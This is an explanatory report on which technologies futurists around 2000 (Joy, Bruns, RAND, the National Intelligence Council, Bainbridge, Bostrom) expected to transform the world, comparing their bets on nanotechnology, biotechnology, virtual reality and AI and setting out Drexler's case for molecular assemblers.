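# Nanotechnology, biotechnology, virtual reality or AI: what futurists around 2000 expected to transform the world, and why most misjudged it

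## The four technologies as they stood in 2000

Around 2000, futurists, engineers and government officials disagreed about which technology would do most to change the coming decades. Molecular nanotechnology, biotechnology, virtual reality and artificial intelligence (AI) all had serious backers. The internet, which was already changing daily life, overshadowed all four. In January 2000, US President Bill Clinton said in *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California* that the World Wide Web had grown from 50 sites to more than 50 million in seven years. None of the four technologies had grown nearly as fast, and they were at very different stages of development.

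### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for using programmed machines to position molecules and build things atom by atom. Its central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would do the building and could also copy itself. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested something similar in a 1959 talk, with each set of tools making a smaller set, down to the scale of atoms. Drexler published his first paper on the idea in 1981, the popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and the technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992.

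Laboratories could already move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip a few atomic diameters above a surface and measures the electrons that leak across the gap. Lutz and Gross (2020), in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms*, describe how Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used such a tip to drag 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM", which they reported in 1990. The job took 22 hours, in an ultrahigh vacuum and at 4 degrees above absolute zero. It also relied on xenon, which clings so weakly to a surface that a tip can pull it along. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and coworkers used a tip to carry out every stage of a chemical reaction that joins two molecules.

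These experiments showed that people could put atoms where they wanted them, but the method was far too slow for manufacturing. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²² atoms, and at the pace of the IBM experiment a single tip would need more than 10¹⁸ years to place them. Drexler's scheme therefore depends on assemblers that copy themselves, because a population that keeps doubling could become large enough to work at a practical speed. Nobody in 2000 had built an assembler or any working part of one.

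The United States government meanwhile adopted the word nanotechnology for something broader. Clinton used the Caltech speech to launch a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and the White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) proposed raising federal spending on the field from $270 million to $497 million in a year. Officials expected nanotechnology to change how "almost everything" is designed and made, from vaccines to car tyres. In a budget announcement archived by NITRD (2000), the federal computing research programme, they compared its promise to that of the transistor and the internet. Clinton asked the Caltech audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could detect tumours only a few cells across.

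The White House (2000) came close to Drexler's idea in one goal on its list, which was to make products "from the bottom-up" out of atoms and molecules. Most of the other goals are better described as nanoscale materials science, the study and use of ordinary materials structured at billionths of a metre. The day after the speech, Drexler's admirers on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, were mocking the sugar cube as a definition of nanotechnology. Wetterau (2000) replied that the image proved only that officials were "out of date", since they had borrowed it from Feynman. The two meanings of nanotechnology need separate scores, because success in making stronger materials is not evidence for assemblers.

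### Biotechnology

Biotechnology is the use and alteration of living cells and their genes to make medicines, crops and other products. By 2000, American regulators had already approved insulin made by engineered bacteria (in 1982) and a tomato engineered to soften slowly (in 1994). Farmers had been planting engineered soybeans and maize on a large scale since 1996.

The main event in biotechnology in 2000 was the draft of the human genome, the full sequence of some three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Clinton announced it on 26 June alongside the leaders of two rival efforts, and the speeches are in the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). Francis Collins, who led the public international project, reported a map covering 97% of the genome, with 85% of that sequenced. Craig Venter's company, Celera Genomics, had begun sequencing only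 nine months before. Its "shotgun" method breaks DNA into many fragments, reads them, and uses computers to fit the overlaps together. Collins and Venter had a working draft, announced nearly ten years into the thirteen-year public project (Ganguly, 2020, *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event*).

Collins said that the public project had done most of its sequencing in the previous 15 months and could now read 1,000 letters of DNA a second. Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Venter saw the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". At Caltech in January, Clinton had said that people took it for granted that within a few years mothers would bring newborns home with a genetic map of each baby's strengths and problems.

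Clinton also set out the work between the draft and the cures: finish the sequence, identify every gene, discover what the genes and their proteins do, and use that knowledge to develop treatments. Only the first of these tasks had moved quickly. Scientists knew so little about the later ones that the gene count Clinton gave at Caltech, 80,000, was about four times the number of protein-coding genes that biologists accept today.

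### Virtual reality

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, defined virtual reality as a set of techniques for creating computer-generated environments in which people can become immersed. The definition was broad enough to include a home video game with three-dimensional graphics and a joystick as a simple case. People's hopes for virtual reality concerned a narrower form, in which a headset or a room-sized display placed the user inside the scene.

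In that narrower sense, virtual reality had already been through a boom and a bust. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina whose laboratory built such systems, dated the excitement to a 1990 *Wall Street Journal* article. In the slides for a 1998 lecture, *Is There Any Real Virtue In Virtual Reality?*, he called what followed a "pack journalism feeding frenzy". The equipment did not live up to the attention. According to IEEE-USA InSight, a headset from VPL, the first commercial virtual reality company, cost more than $10,000, and one rival's workstation cost $70,000.

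Cheap virtual reality products sold at first and then disappointed their buyers. Mattel sold 654,000 PowerGloves in the six weeks before Christmas 1989. The toy was derived from a glove that VPL had developed for NASA, but few programs used it, users found it inconsistent, and it failed. Nintendo's Virtual Boy, a tabletop viewer with a stereoscopic picture, sold around 770,000 units in the mid-1990s. Nintendo Life's *Turns out the history of the Virtual Boy is more interesting* (2016) repeats the common claim that it turned the public against virtual reality, though it did not track the wearer's head and so offered little immersion to judge. Zachara and Zagal call it perhaps the highest-profile commercial failure of any video game platform. According to heise online's *Virtual reality in the 90s*, Virtuality, which put headsets into amusement arcades, filed for bankruptcy in 1997 after demand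 stagnated and a home version with Atari failed.

Professional users were doing better. The Council reported that pilots were training in simulators, car makers were designing new models in digital environments and surgeons were developing procedures. It titled its chapter "Virtual Reality Comes of Age". Some people still had high hopes for the technology despite the bankruptcies. In October 2000 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University by video that virtual reality was "going to be the next big thing". He thought it might be so much more attractive than real life that it could end the human race, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000).

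### Artificial intelligence

The National Research Council defined AI as the part of computer science concerned with systems that show characteristics of human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. The field's most famous achievement by 2000 came in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching some 200 million positions a second. People could learn little about the rest of the field from the win, because a chess program could only play chess.

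Scientists and funders held AI in low regard in 2000 because of disappointments that began in the 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Some of these systems paid for themselves, but the AI pioneer John McCarthy called others "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice made them obsolete. The market for expensive computers built to run AI software collapsed when ordinary workstations caught up. According to the Council's figures, federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but one of the budgets that supported basic AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. *Between the Booms* (Haigh, 2024) found that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and was lowest around 1999.

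AI software was in wide use, mostly under other names. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed banking systems that detected credit card fraud and telephone systems that understood speech. Microsoft built the assistant in Office 97 on a research project that estimated from users' actions when they needed help. The Council said that AI's main commercial successes were hidden inside larger programs and that none had shown general human intelligence. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units, were a minor branch of AI. A sceptical essay in *American Heritage* called them "extremely crude simulations", with thousands of artificial neurons compared with the brain's more than 10 billion.

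The promises came largely from people who expected computers to keep improving quickly. At the Carnegie Mellon conference, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, meaning machines able to do the range of intellectual work that people can do. Hans Moravec, founder of the university's mobile robot laboratory, expected home robots by 2010. Scientific American noted that Herbert Simon, another speaker and a Nobel laureate in economics, had predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work humans can do by 1985. The magazine added that a graduate student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that stacked a dishwasher. Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, expected none of the grander predictions to come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. His objection left open whether such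 machines were possible.

### Who made the forecasts

Independent futurists such as Clarke and Kurzweil wrote and spoke for the general public. They covered many fields, and no employer or funding agency held them accountable for the dates they predicted.

Transhumanists, a smaller and overlapping group, hold that people should use technology to escape the limits of human biology. In the 1990s many of them met through the Extropians mailing list and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. They read the technical arguments closely and cared about the difference between molecular assemblers and improved materials, such as those used in stronger tyres.

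Working engineers knew the equipment from experience, which made some of them cautious. Brooks published an assessment of the field, *What's Real About Virtual Reality?*, in 1999, the year he won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Others were much less cautious. Moravec told the Carnegie Mellon audience how easily a robot of the 1990s could lose track of its own position, yet he had also written that people's brains might one day be downloaded into a computer. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, expected these technologies to become so powerful that he wrote a famous essay in 2000 asking for limits on them.

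Government panels and officials usually made forecasts while seeking or defending funding. In a July 2000 letter carried by SpaceNews (2000), Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, told members of Congress that nanotechnology's impact might be comparable to that of information technology or molecular biology. He sent the letter with a plan to spend $495 million. The National Research Council had no single programme to promote, but it was arguing that federal research money had paid off. Both had reasons to stress the technologies' promise and to avoid dates that voters could check.

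Futurists also expected the four technologies to overlap. Kurzweil expected molecule-sized robots in the brain's blood vessels to deliver fully immersive virtual reality within 50 years. Brooks's laboratory had already built a virtual reality interface for a scanning tunnelling microscope. *Forward 150 / Back 150*, an Elon University timeline of predictions made between 2000 and 2006, lists genetic profiling by 2015, immersive virtual reality and ubiquitous robots by 2025, and a singularity in the two decades after that. The singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee.

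### What counts as a right bet

It is fairer to score a forecast's choice of technology separately from its date. Simon's 1965 forecast got the date plainly wrong, since no machine of 1985 came close, but that does not settle whether he was wrong to bet on thinking machines. Clarke's "next big thing" names a technology but no date, so it can earn credit only for the choice. The nanotechnology officials said that some of their goals might take "20 or more years", which sets an earliest date but no latest one. A forecast that needs two technologies, as Kurzweil's forecast of virtual reality did, fails if either is missing.

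Judging the choice of technology also requires a test, because all four exist in some form today and almost any backer can claim some success. Here, a technology "dominates" if it does well on three measures: how far it reaches into daily life, what share of investment it draws, and how much it changes work in other fields. In 2000 these measures favoured biotechnology. Its products were on farms and in pharmacies, and the $1 billion increase that Clinton requested for the National Institutes of Health that year was twice the entire nanotechnology budget.

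In late 2026 AI leads the other technologies on all three measures: more than a billion people use it, it attracts far more new investment than they do, and programmers, mathematicians and biologists rely on it in their work. The ranking could still change, because biotechnology may yet do more for human health than any software, and several dates that forecasters gave around 2000, including Kurzweil's 2030, have not yet arrived.

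## Who bet on what, from 1995 to 2008

Many futurists around 2000 never chose between technologies, though the claim that most of them guessed wrong assumes they did. *Wired* magazine's 1995 poll on nanotechnology, for instance, asked experts only about that field, so their answers don't show how they rated it against other technologies. Better evidence comes from people who compared several technologies and put them in order or gave dates for them. Essayists, intelligence analysts, magazine editors and academics published such comparisons between the late 1990s and 2008.

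### Which would come first

The best-known forecast is Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, but not virtual reality, as the most powerful technologies of the new century. He grouped them because engineered microbes, nanoscale assemblers and intelligent robots could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. By robotics he meant machines that could do people's work and might one day replace them, so the term covered what this report calls AI.

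Joy had very different amounts of evidence for the three technologies. He described genetic engineering as already "very far along", with about 50 engineered crops approved for unlimited release in the United States. His case for assemblers relied on an expected breakthrough, which he called "quite likely within the next 20 years". He wrote only that growing computer power seemed to make intelligent robots possible by 2030, not that they were likely.

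Joy had doubted both later forecasts until shortly before he wrote. He had admired Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and spoken at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. Years of writing fragile software had also made him think intelligent machines were very far off. In the autumn of 1998 Ray Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy began to take such machines seriously as a near-term possibility. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, was now practical.

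Hasslacher's news supported both of Joy's dates. Joy expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative" within the decade and to draw investment into every other kind of nanotechnology. He had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to run into physical limits around 2010. If molecules could replace etched transistors, he thought, progress could continue for another 30 years, and computers in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (Doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives a factor of about a million.) He thought this would be enough for the thinking machines that Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had forecast from trends in computing power.

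Two of Joy's three bets therefore rested on one colleague's report about one laboratory technique. That technique was also far from an assembler, because a molecule that switches a current does not put other molecules in place. No one had built an assembler by 2020, when Joy's 20 years ended. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, dismisses Joy's nanomachines as a science fiction cliché and treats the essay mainly as a sign of how sure people were in 2000 that the technology boom would last. His verdict is fair on assemblers but too harsh on intelligent machines, which look much more plausible now than they did to most of Joy's readers and whose predicted date has not yet passed.

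Around the same time, the Foresight Institute was running a project to update *Engines of Creation*. In *EoC 2000*, on the institute's website, Bryan Bruns listed the most important changes since the book came out in 1986. One was that AI had produced no big breakthroughs. Meanwhile, chip makers were investing heavily in nanoscale technology to keep up with Moore's law, and biotechnology was advancing rapidly. He concluded that nanotechnology would probably arrive before AI.

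Whether AI or nanotechnology would arrive first mattered to people planning for assemblers. Some feared a "two-week revolution", in which nanotechnology would arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Bruns argued that if AI did not arrive first, nanotechnology would more probably develop gradually through ordinary engineering, giving society time to adapt.

Bruns was right about the state of AI in 2000, but he wrongly assumed that the slowest-moving field would remain the slowest. He also counted chip makers' spending as progress towards nanotechnology, which was correct only in the broad sense of that term. Smaller transistors do little to bring an assembler closer, but they make computers faster, which helps AI.

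### Government forecasts

The National Intelligence Council, a small centre for long-range thinking within the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2015* in December 2000 after 15 months of consultation with outside experts. The Council named seven forces that would shape the world, including population, natural resources and technology, and said that no single one would dominate.

Among technologies, the Council put the spread of information technology and new uses of biotechnology "at the crest of the wave". It reported that most experts considered the information revolution the most significant global change since the Industrial Revolution, and it saw a prospect of universal wireless internet access through hand-held devices. It expected that by 2015 biotechnology would have cured some enduring diseases and would be producing drugs tailored to patients' genes, though mainly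 for people in the West and the wealthy elsewhere. Its section on science and technology mentions neither AI nor virtual reality.

The Council had fairly high confidence in its projections of population and resources, which extended existing trends. It called its views on technology more speculative, because they depended on choices that governments and societies had yet to make.

It had also asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, to look at technology in more detail. RAND's *The Global Technology Revolution* was published in 2001 and covered biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology. The Council had also included information technology among the fields that might have dominant effects by 2015, but other researchers studied it separately, so the report's lack of a chapter on computing was not a bet against computers.

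RAND used its strongest language about biotechnology. In *The Global Technology Revolution* it called the field's effects potentially "the most startling" of all, expected a marked acceleration in the lengthening of human life by 2015, and thought that people might be able to clone humans by then. For three technologies it also sketched an optimistic and a modest path to 2015, together with the conditions that would help or hinder each:

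- **Genetically modified foods.** On the optimistic path they would be widespread and would improve nutrition, harvests and the environment. On the modest path, regulation or a lack of investment would leave farmers relying more on traditional methods.
- **Smart materials**, which sense and respond to their surroundings. They would either find a wide range of new uses or spread slowly because of limited funding, a shortage of skilled workers or public dislike of being monitored.
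- **Nanotechnology.** RAND found "a striking range of opinions" here. The optimistic path led to Drexler's vision, with molecular manufacturing on a global scale. The modest one led to smaller and cheaper computer chips that kept Moore's law going.

RAND leaned towards the modest path for nanotechnology. It classed molecular manufacturing as a "wild card", a technology that would have large effects by 2015 only if researchers made unexpected breakthroughs. It thought it reasonable to expect a small-scale working capability within 15 years, which proved too hopeful, and called large-scale effects uncertain. It also disagreed with Joy about molecular electronics, the subject that had changed his mind, and did not expect it to have significant effects by 2015.

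Paths this far apart can hardly turn out wrong, so they are of little use as forecasts. *The Global Technology Revolution* includes a table of how nine innovations might reinforce one another, which RAND presented as an exploration of what was possible, not a prediction. A later RAND study, which looked ahead to 2020, described its contents as "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)". Only RAND's firmer statements, such as the one about life spans, can be judged right or wrong.

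The Council and RAND reports should not count as independent forecasts, because some passages match almost word for word. Both predicted, for example, that quantum dots (semiconductor crystals a few billionths of a metre across) could revolutionise chemical labelling by 2015. The Council's December intelligence forecast also repeated, in nearly the same words, a claim the White House had made in January to promote its budget request, that nanotechnology would change how almost everything is made.

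### Magazine lists and expert panels

*Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened 2001 with a list of ten emerging technologies that it expected to change the world. *Plastic chips, brain machines* (Fried, 2000) reported all ten. Half were mainly software: data mining, which finds patterns in large databases; natural-language processing, which lets computers handle ordinary speech and writing; copy protection for digital works; identification by fingerprints or faces; and better ways to organise sprawling programs. Two were hardware: transistors made of bendable plastic and tiny crystals that steer light. The other three were robot design, direct links between brains and machines, and microfluidics, the handling of very small amounts of liquid.

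David Rotman, the deputy editor, told Fried that the editors had wanted newly emerging technologies that would begin to have a major impact over the next five years. The list included data mining, natural-language processing and robot design, which all overlap with AI, but it did not mention AI by name. The editors thought language processing was close to fulfilling its promise, although the best commercial speech software could then only take dictation or obey simple commands. It took much longer than five years, but language processing was the branch of AI that eventually reached the widest public. Neither molecular nanotechnology nor virtual reality made the list.

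A year and a half later, the editors of MIT Technology Review had grown enthusiastic about nanotechnology. In *The State of Innovation* (2002), they wrote that it had progressed faster than "even its most rash advocates imagined". Their examples were very fast computers and cheap medical tests, so the claim could be true only of nanoscale materials science. The most rash advocates had imagined assemblers, which were no closer to being built.

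Researchers at George Washington University used a more formal procedure, a Delphi-type survey, which pools the estimates of a panel of experts. *The GWU Forecast of Emerging Technologies* describes the survey, which covered 85 technologies. For each one, the panel estimated the year of arrival, the probability that it would arrive, the size of its market and the country that would lead. The university's top ten for the following decade included portable wireless computers, fuel-cell cars, software assistants that would learn people's routines, genetically altered organisms and smart mobile robots, but again left out assemblers and virtual reality.

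*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report issued by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, backed nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science together, and argued that the greatest gains would come from combining them. It predicted advances such as fast, direct connections between brains and machines within 10 to 20 years. Critics at the time found this hard to take seriously, and *Carried Away with Convergence*, in The New Atlantis, likened the report's tone to that of a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000.

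William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, one of the report's editors, later asked contributors to estimate when these hopes would be realized. For his *Survey of NBIC Applications* (the letters stand for the four fields), 26 of them estimated dates for 76 applications, and he recorded the median for each. Nine of the 20 applications listed in the 2002 overview had median dates after 2022, the end of the overview's 20-year period. The median date for direct connections between brains and machines was 2030.

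The same panel gave 2030 as the date for both virtual reality as comfortable as real life and control over the genetics of people, animals and crops. It expected mass-produced molecular motors in 2040, surgical nanorobots in 2050, and machines equivalent to the human brain in 2085, the latest date for any of the 76 applications. It rated the benefit of these machines at 5.6 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the nanorobots.

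Bainbridge offered the dates as a measure of how distant each goal seemed, and did not expect them to be accurate. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* (2014), a later review, noted that few of the contributors seemed to work on AI. The 2085 date for a machine equal to the brain therefore reflects what scientists and officials in neighbouring fields believed. The dates also depended heavily on how each application was worded. The same panel gave 2025, 60 years earlier, as the date by which many people would carry a personal computer system that understood their emotions and acted as an "artificial intelligence advisor". That forecast has held up well, since by 2025 many people were asking chatbots on their phones for personal advice.

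Some people who knew computing well were just as doubtful about AI. When the Pew Research Center (2006) asked experts about a future in which automated systems escape human control, the programmer Seth Finkelstein replied that the AI threat was "always around 20 years away, whatever the year". Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley and Google, called the idea a great science fiction plot but did not see it happening. Their doubts were about machines taking over, though, and someone who shared them could still expect AI to become very useful.

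### Rankings of danger

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the ways a sudden disaster could wipe out humanity, roughly in order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in third. Badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people but given the wrong goals, came fourth, and a genetically engineered disease came fifth. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

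He put nanotechnology first because of what mature assemblers could do. Self-copying machines the size of bacteria could consume or poison the living world. A defence looked harder to build than the weapon, and inspectors would struggle to police production because it needed neither rare isotopes nor large factories. These are reasons to fear the technology if it arrives, but they do not help predict when it will.

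That is why a ranking of risks is only indirect evidence of a bet. The probability that a technology causes a disaster is the product of two other probabilities:

P(disaster) = P(the technology arrives) × P(disaster, if it arrives)

Suppose someone gives assemblers a 20% chance of arriving and a 25% chance of killing everyone if they do, but thinks AI is certain to arrive and has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Both then carry a 5% risk of killing everyone, although this person considers AI five times as likely to arrive. The measure also leaves out harmless successes, so harmless virtual reality would not register even if every home had it.

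The same problem affects the survey that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported from a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford that July. They asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers for the new technologies were:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
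|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The answers do imply a minimum level of belief in assemblers. The typical participant gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing a million people by 2100. To be consistent, they must also have seen at least a 25% chance that someone would build such weapons by then. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 10% for AI, but participants may have thought AI far more likely than that. They put the chance that AI would cause extinction at half the chance that it would kill a million people, compared with a fifth for nanotechnology weapons and a fifteenth for pandemics. They seem to have thought that an AI disaster would be unusually likely to kill everyone.

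Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some participants may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also warned that people tend to overrate risks that come easily to mind and to give a higher total when a danger is split into separate items. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also not representative of forecasters in general.

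### How many guessed wrong

These ten comparisons support a narrower version of the claim that most forecasters guessed wrong. Five put molecular nanotechnology ahead of advanced AI, either in timing or in danger, and none put AI ahead. Joy expected assemblers ten years before intelligent robots, Bruns also expected nanotechnology first, and Bainbridge's panel put surgical nanorobots 35 years before machines equal to the brain. Bostrom and the Oxford participants ranked nanotechnology as the greater danger, though the Oxford participants rated the two equally likely to cause extinction. Some forecasters, notably Kurzweil and Moravec, centred their forecasts on thinking machines, but they were a minority.

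None of the other five comparisons ranked nanotechnology against AI. The Council, *Technology Review* and the George Washington panel all featured information technology prominently, and the Council and RAND expected a great deal from biotechnology. Information technology was a good bet, but predicting its importance only partly anticipated AI, since few of these forecasters expected computers to write or reason.

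The ten forecasts are also not fully independent. Bostrom contributed to two, RAND's work overlapped with the Council's, and Bainbridge drew his panel from contributors to the converging technologies reports. Nearly all the forecasters worked in the United States or at Oxford. The record is therefore good evidence of what a connected group of English-speaking technologists and officials believed, but much weaker evidence about futurists in general.

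| Source | Favoured technology | Date given | Degree of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWU forecast | Mostly information technology, with some biotechnology and energy | A year for each of 85 technologies | High: a probability for each |
| Joy | Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together | Assemblers by about 2020, intelligent robots by 2030 | Low on assemblers, moderate on robots |
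| Bruns | Nanotechnology before AI | None | Moderate: "likely" |
| National Intelligence Council | Information technology and biotechnology | 2015 | High: no single force dominates |
| *Technology Review* list, in Fried | Ten technologies, mostly in computing | Major impact to begin within five years | Moderate: spread over ten choices |
| RAND | Biotechnology, with molecular manufacturing as a wild card | 2015 | High: optimistic and modest paths |
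| Converging technologies report (2002) | Four fields combined | 10 to 20 years | Low on dates, high on choice of field |
| Bostrom | Nanotechnology as the greatest extinction risk | None | High: order offered for discussion |
| Bainbridge | Virtual reality and genetics first, brain-like machines last | 2030 to 2085 | Moderate: single median years, which he did not expect to be accurate |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Engineered pandemics and nanotechnology as the likeliest mass killers, AI level with nanotechnology on extinction | Before 2100 | High: probabilities, with stated biases |

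## The case for molecular nanotechnology

Joy and Bruns both took their idea of the assembler from Eric Drexler. As an undergraduate at MIT in the 1970s, Drexler read about the molecular machines that biologists had found inside living things, and wondered what people could build with similar machines. By 1992, when he published *Nanosystems*, he had developed an argument, starting from cell biology, for a new way of making almost anything. He explained much of it in a long interview, Eisenhart's *Nanotechnology* (1992).

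### From cells to assemblers

Drexler started from the fact that cells already build things with molecular machines. A ribosome follows the instructions in a genetic message to link small molecules into a protein. Some of those proteins are also machines, and together they build organisms from bacteria to redwood trees. Machines of this size can therefore exist, follow instructions and make more machines. In 1981 Drexler argued that people could design proteins, when many scientists thought this impossible because a long, floppy molecule can fold in so many ways. He told Eisenhart that William DeGrado of DuPont had designed a protein from scratch in 1988, and that several other groups had since done the same.

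Drexler did not want to stop at proteins, which are soft and mostly work in water. He expected engineers to use protein machines to make tools from stiffer materials, and then to use those tools to make better ones, until they had parts as rigid as diamond. Stiffness matters because heat keeps every part of a molecular machine vibrating, and an arm that shakes too much will put atoms in the wrong places. *Nanosystems* treats this problem with a standard formula from physics:

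σ = √(kT / s)

Here σ is the typical distance by which heat knocks the tip of the arm off target, T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The arm's stiffness, s, is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical error of about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre), or roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, which is about 0.15 nanometres. An arm with a hundredth of that stiffness would typically miss by 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom.

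The finished machinery would also work behind a gas-tight wall, with no loose molecules to interfere. Drexler thought chemists missed the importance of this because they were used to molecules that drift and collide in every possible position. When one chemist dismissed a proposed structure as unstable, Drexler replied that it would react only if it hit another copy of itself at a particular angle, which would never happen in a machine that held every part in place.

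By 1992 Drexler and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory in California, had designed several machine parts on a computer, including bearings made of hundreds to thousands of atoms and a planetary gear, which changes the speed of rotation. They chose where each atom would go, then tested the designs with software that chemists use to predict how molecules behave. The software approximates the forces between atoms, lets the atoms settle, and can add heat to show how much the part would shake. The designs were stable in these simulations. According to *Nanotech engines of hyperbole*, a 1993 article in *Wired*, even sceptical chemists had to admit that the bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place.

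Most of the difficulty lay in that last condition. A simulation starts with a finished part, so it doesn't show how to make one. Drexler told Eisenhart that nothing like the tools of 1992 could make these parts, because a tool would have to place highly reactive molecules precisely in three dimensions.

If someone built an assembler, its ability to copy itself would make its products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains this with a potato, which contains intricate molecular machinery but costs less than a dollar a pound, because a potato with soil, water, air and sunlight can make more potatoes. In *Engines of Creation* Drexler imagined an assembler system of about a billion atoms that could handle a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 69 billion of them, weighing about a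 milligram in total. After another five and a half hours they would weigh more than a kilogram. Even if the first assembler cost billions of dollars, later ones would cost little more than their raw materials and energy.

Drexler later gave up the free-standing assembler. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) called tiny self-copying machines needlessly complex and described desktop factories instead. A 10-kilogram factory would produce 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, so in principle it could make another factory just as quickly. The economic argument therefore still applied to the new design. Drexler also hoped to dispel the popular image of robot bugs that eat the world, which he blamed for turning American officials against his ideas.

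Whoever had such a factory could make computers, solar panels or spacecraft parts from cheap chemicals and a digital design. Doctors could use machines smaller than a cell to find and destroy cancer cells, though Drexler told Eisenhart that immortality was impossible because nothing lasts forever. Armies could use the same factories to make weapons. In 1992 Drexler feared that a focus on weapons would lead governments to classify the research as military, setting off a rivalry between nations and then a war. A blogger left one of his talks convinced that people had to act on nanotechnology if they wanted to stay free (Idle Words, 2003).

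Some of Drexler's supporters thought that whoever prepared first would take the lead. Engineers could design products on computers for years before anyone could make them, a practice supporters called design-ahead. Once the first assembler worked, the products could follow very quickly. McKendree, writing for the Foresight Institute, warned that research organisations that waited for a first demonstration might not have time to catch up.

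Drexler presented the case to a Senate subcommittee in 1992. Al Gore, a member of the subcommittee who became vice-president a few months later, said he could not remember a more interesting panel, according to Creative Loafing.

### Designing machines that nobody can build yet

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. Engineers normally design things they can make with existing tools. An exploratory engineer ignores that limit and asks whether a machine could work given known physics and materials. Drexler explains his favourite comparison, with rockets, in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were therefore confident that a multistage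 rocket could reach orbit.

An exploratory engineer needs only one design that works, and can choose the one that is easiest to analyse even if others would perform better. The computer in *Nanosystems* uses tiny sliding rods, like a nineteenth-century calculating machine, because Drexler could work out how they would behave. Each processor would be smaller than a bacterium and run at about a billion cycles a second. He estimated that such machines could carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power. The fastest supercomputers of the time managed around 10¹⁰ operations a second, so a machine a billion times as fast would need about 1,000 watts, roughly the power of a small electric heater. Drexler therefore told Eisenhart that such a machine would fit in a desktop box and need only a fan to cool it. He and Merkle were already looking at electronic designs, so the sliding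 rods gave a low estimate of what molecular computers might do.

This caution made *Nanosystems* harder to dismiss than *Engines of Creation*. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making foundation, that the later book covered a smaller range of materials and products and met a stricter standard of proof. He also said he had never claimed that an assembler could make every possible object. Even so, there was little experimental evidence to check his calculations against. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed his figures for error rates, speed and energy efficiency and found that such quantities "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", a finding Drexler himself quotes.

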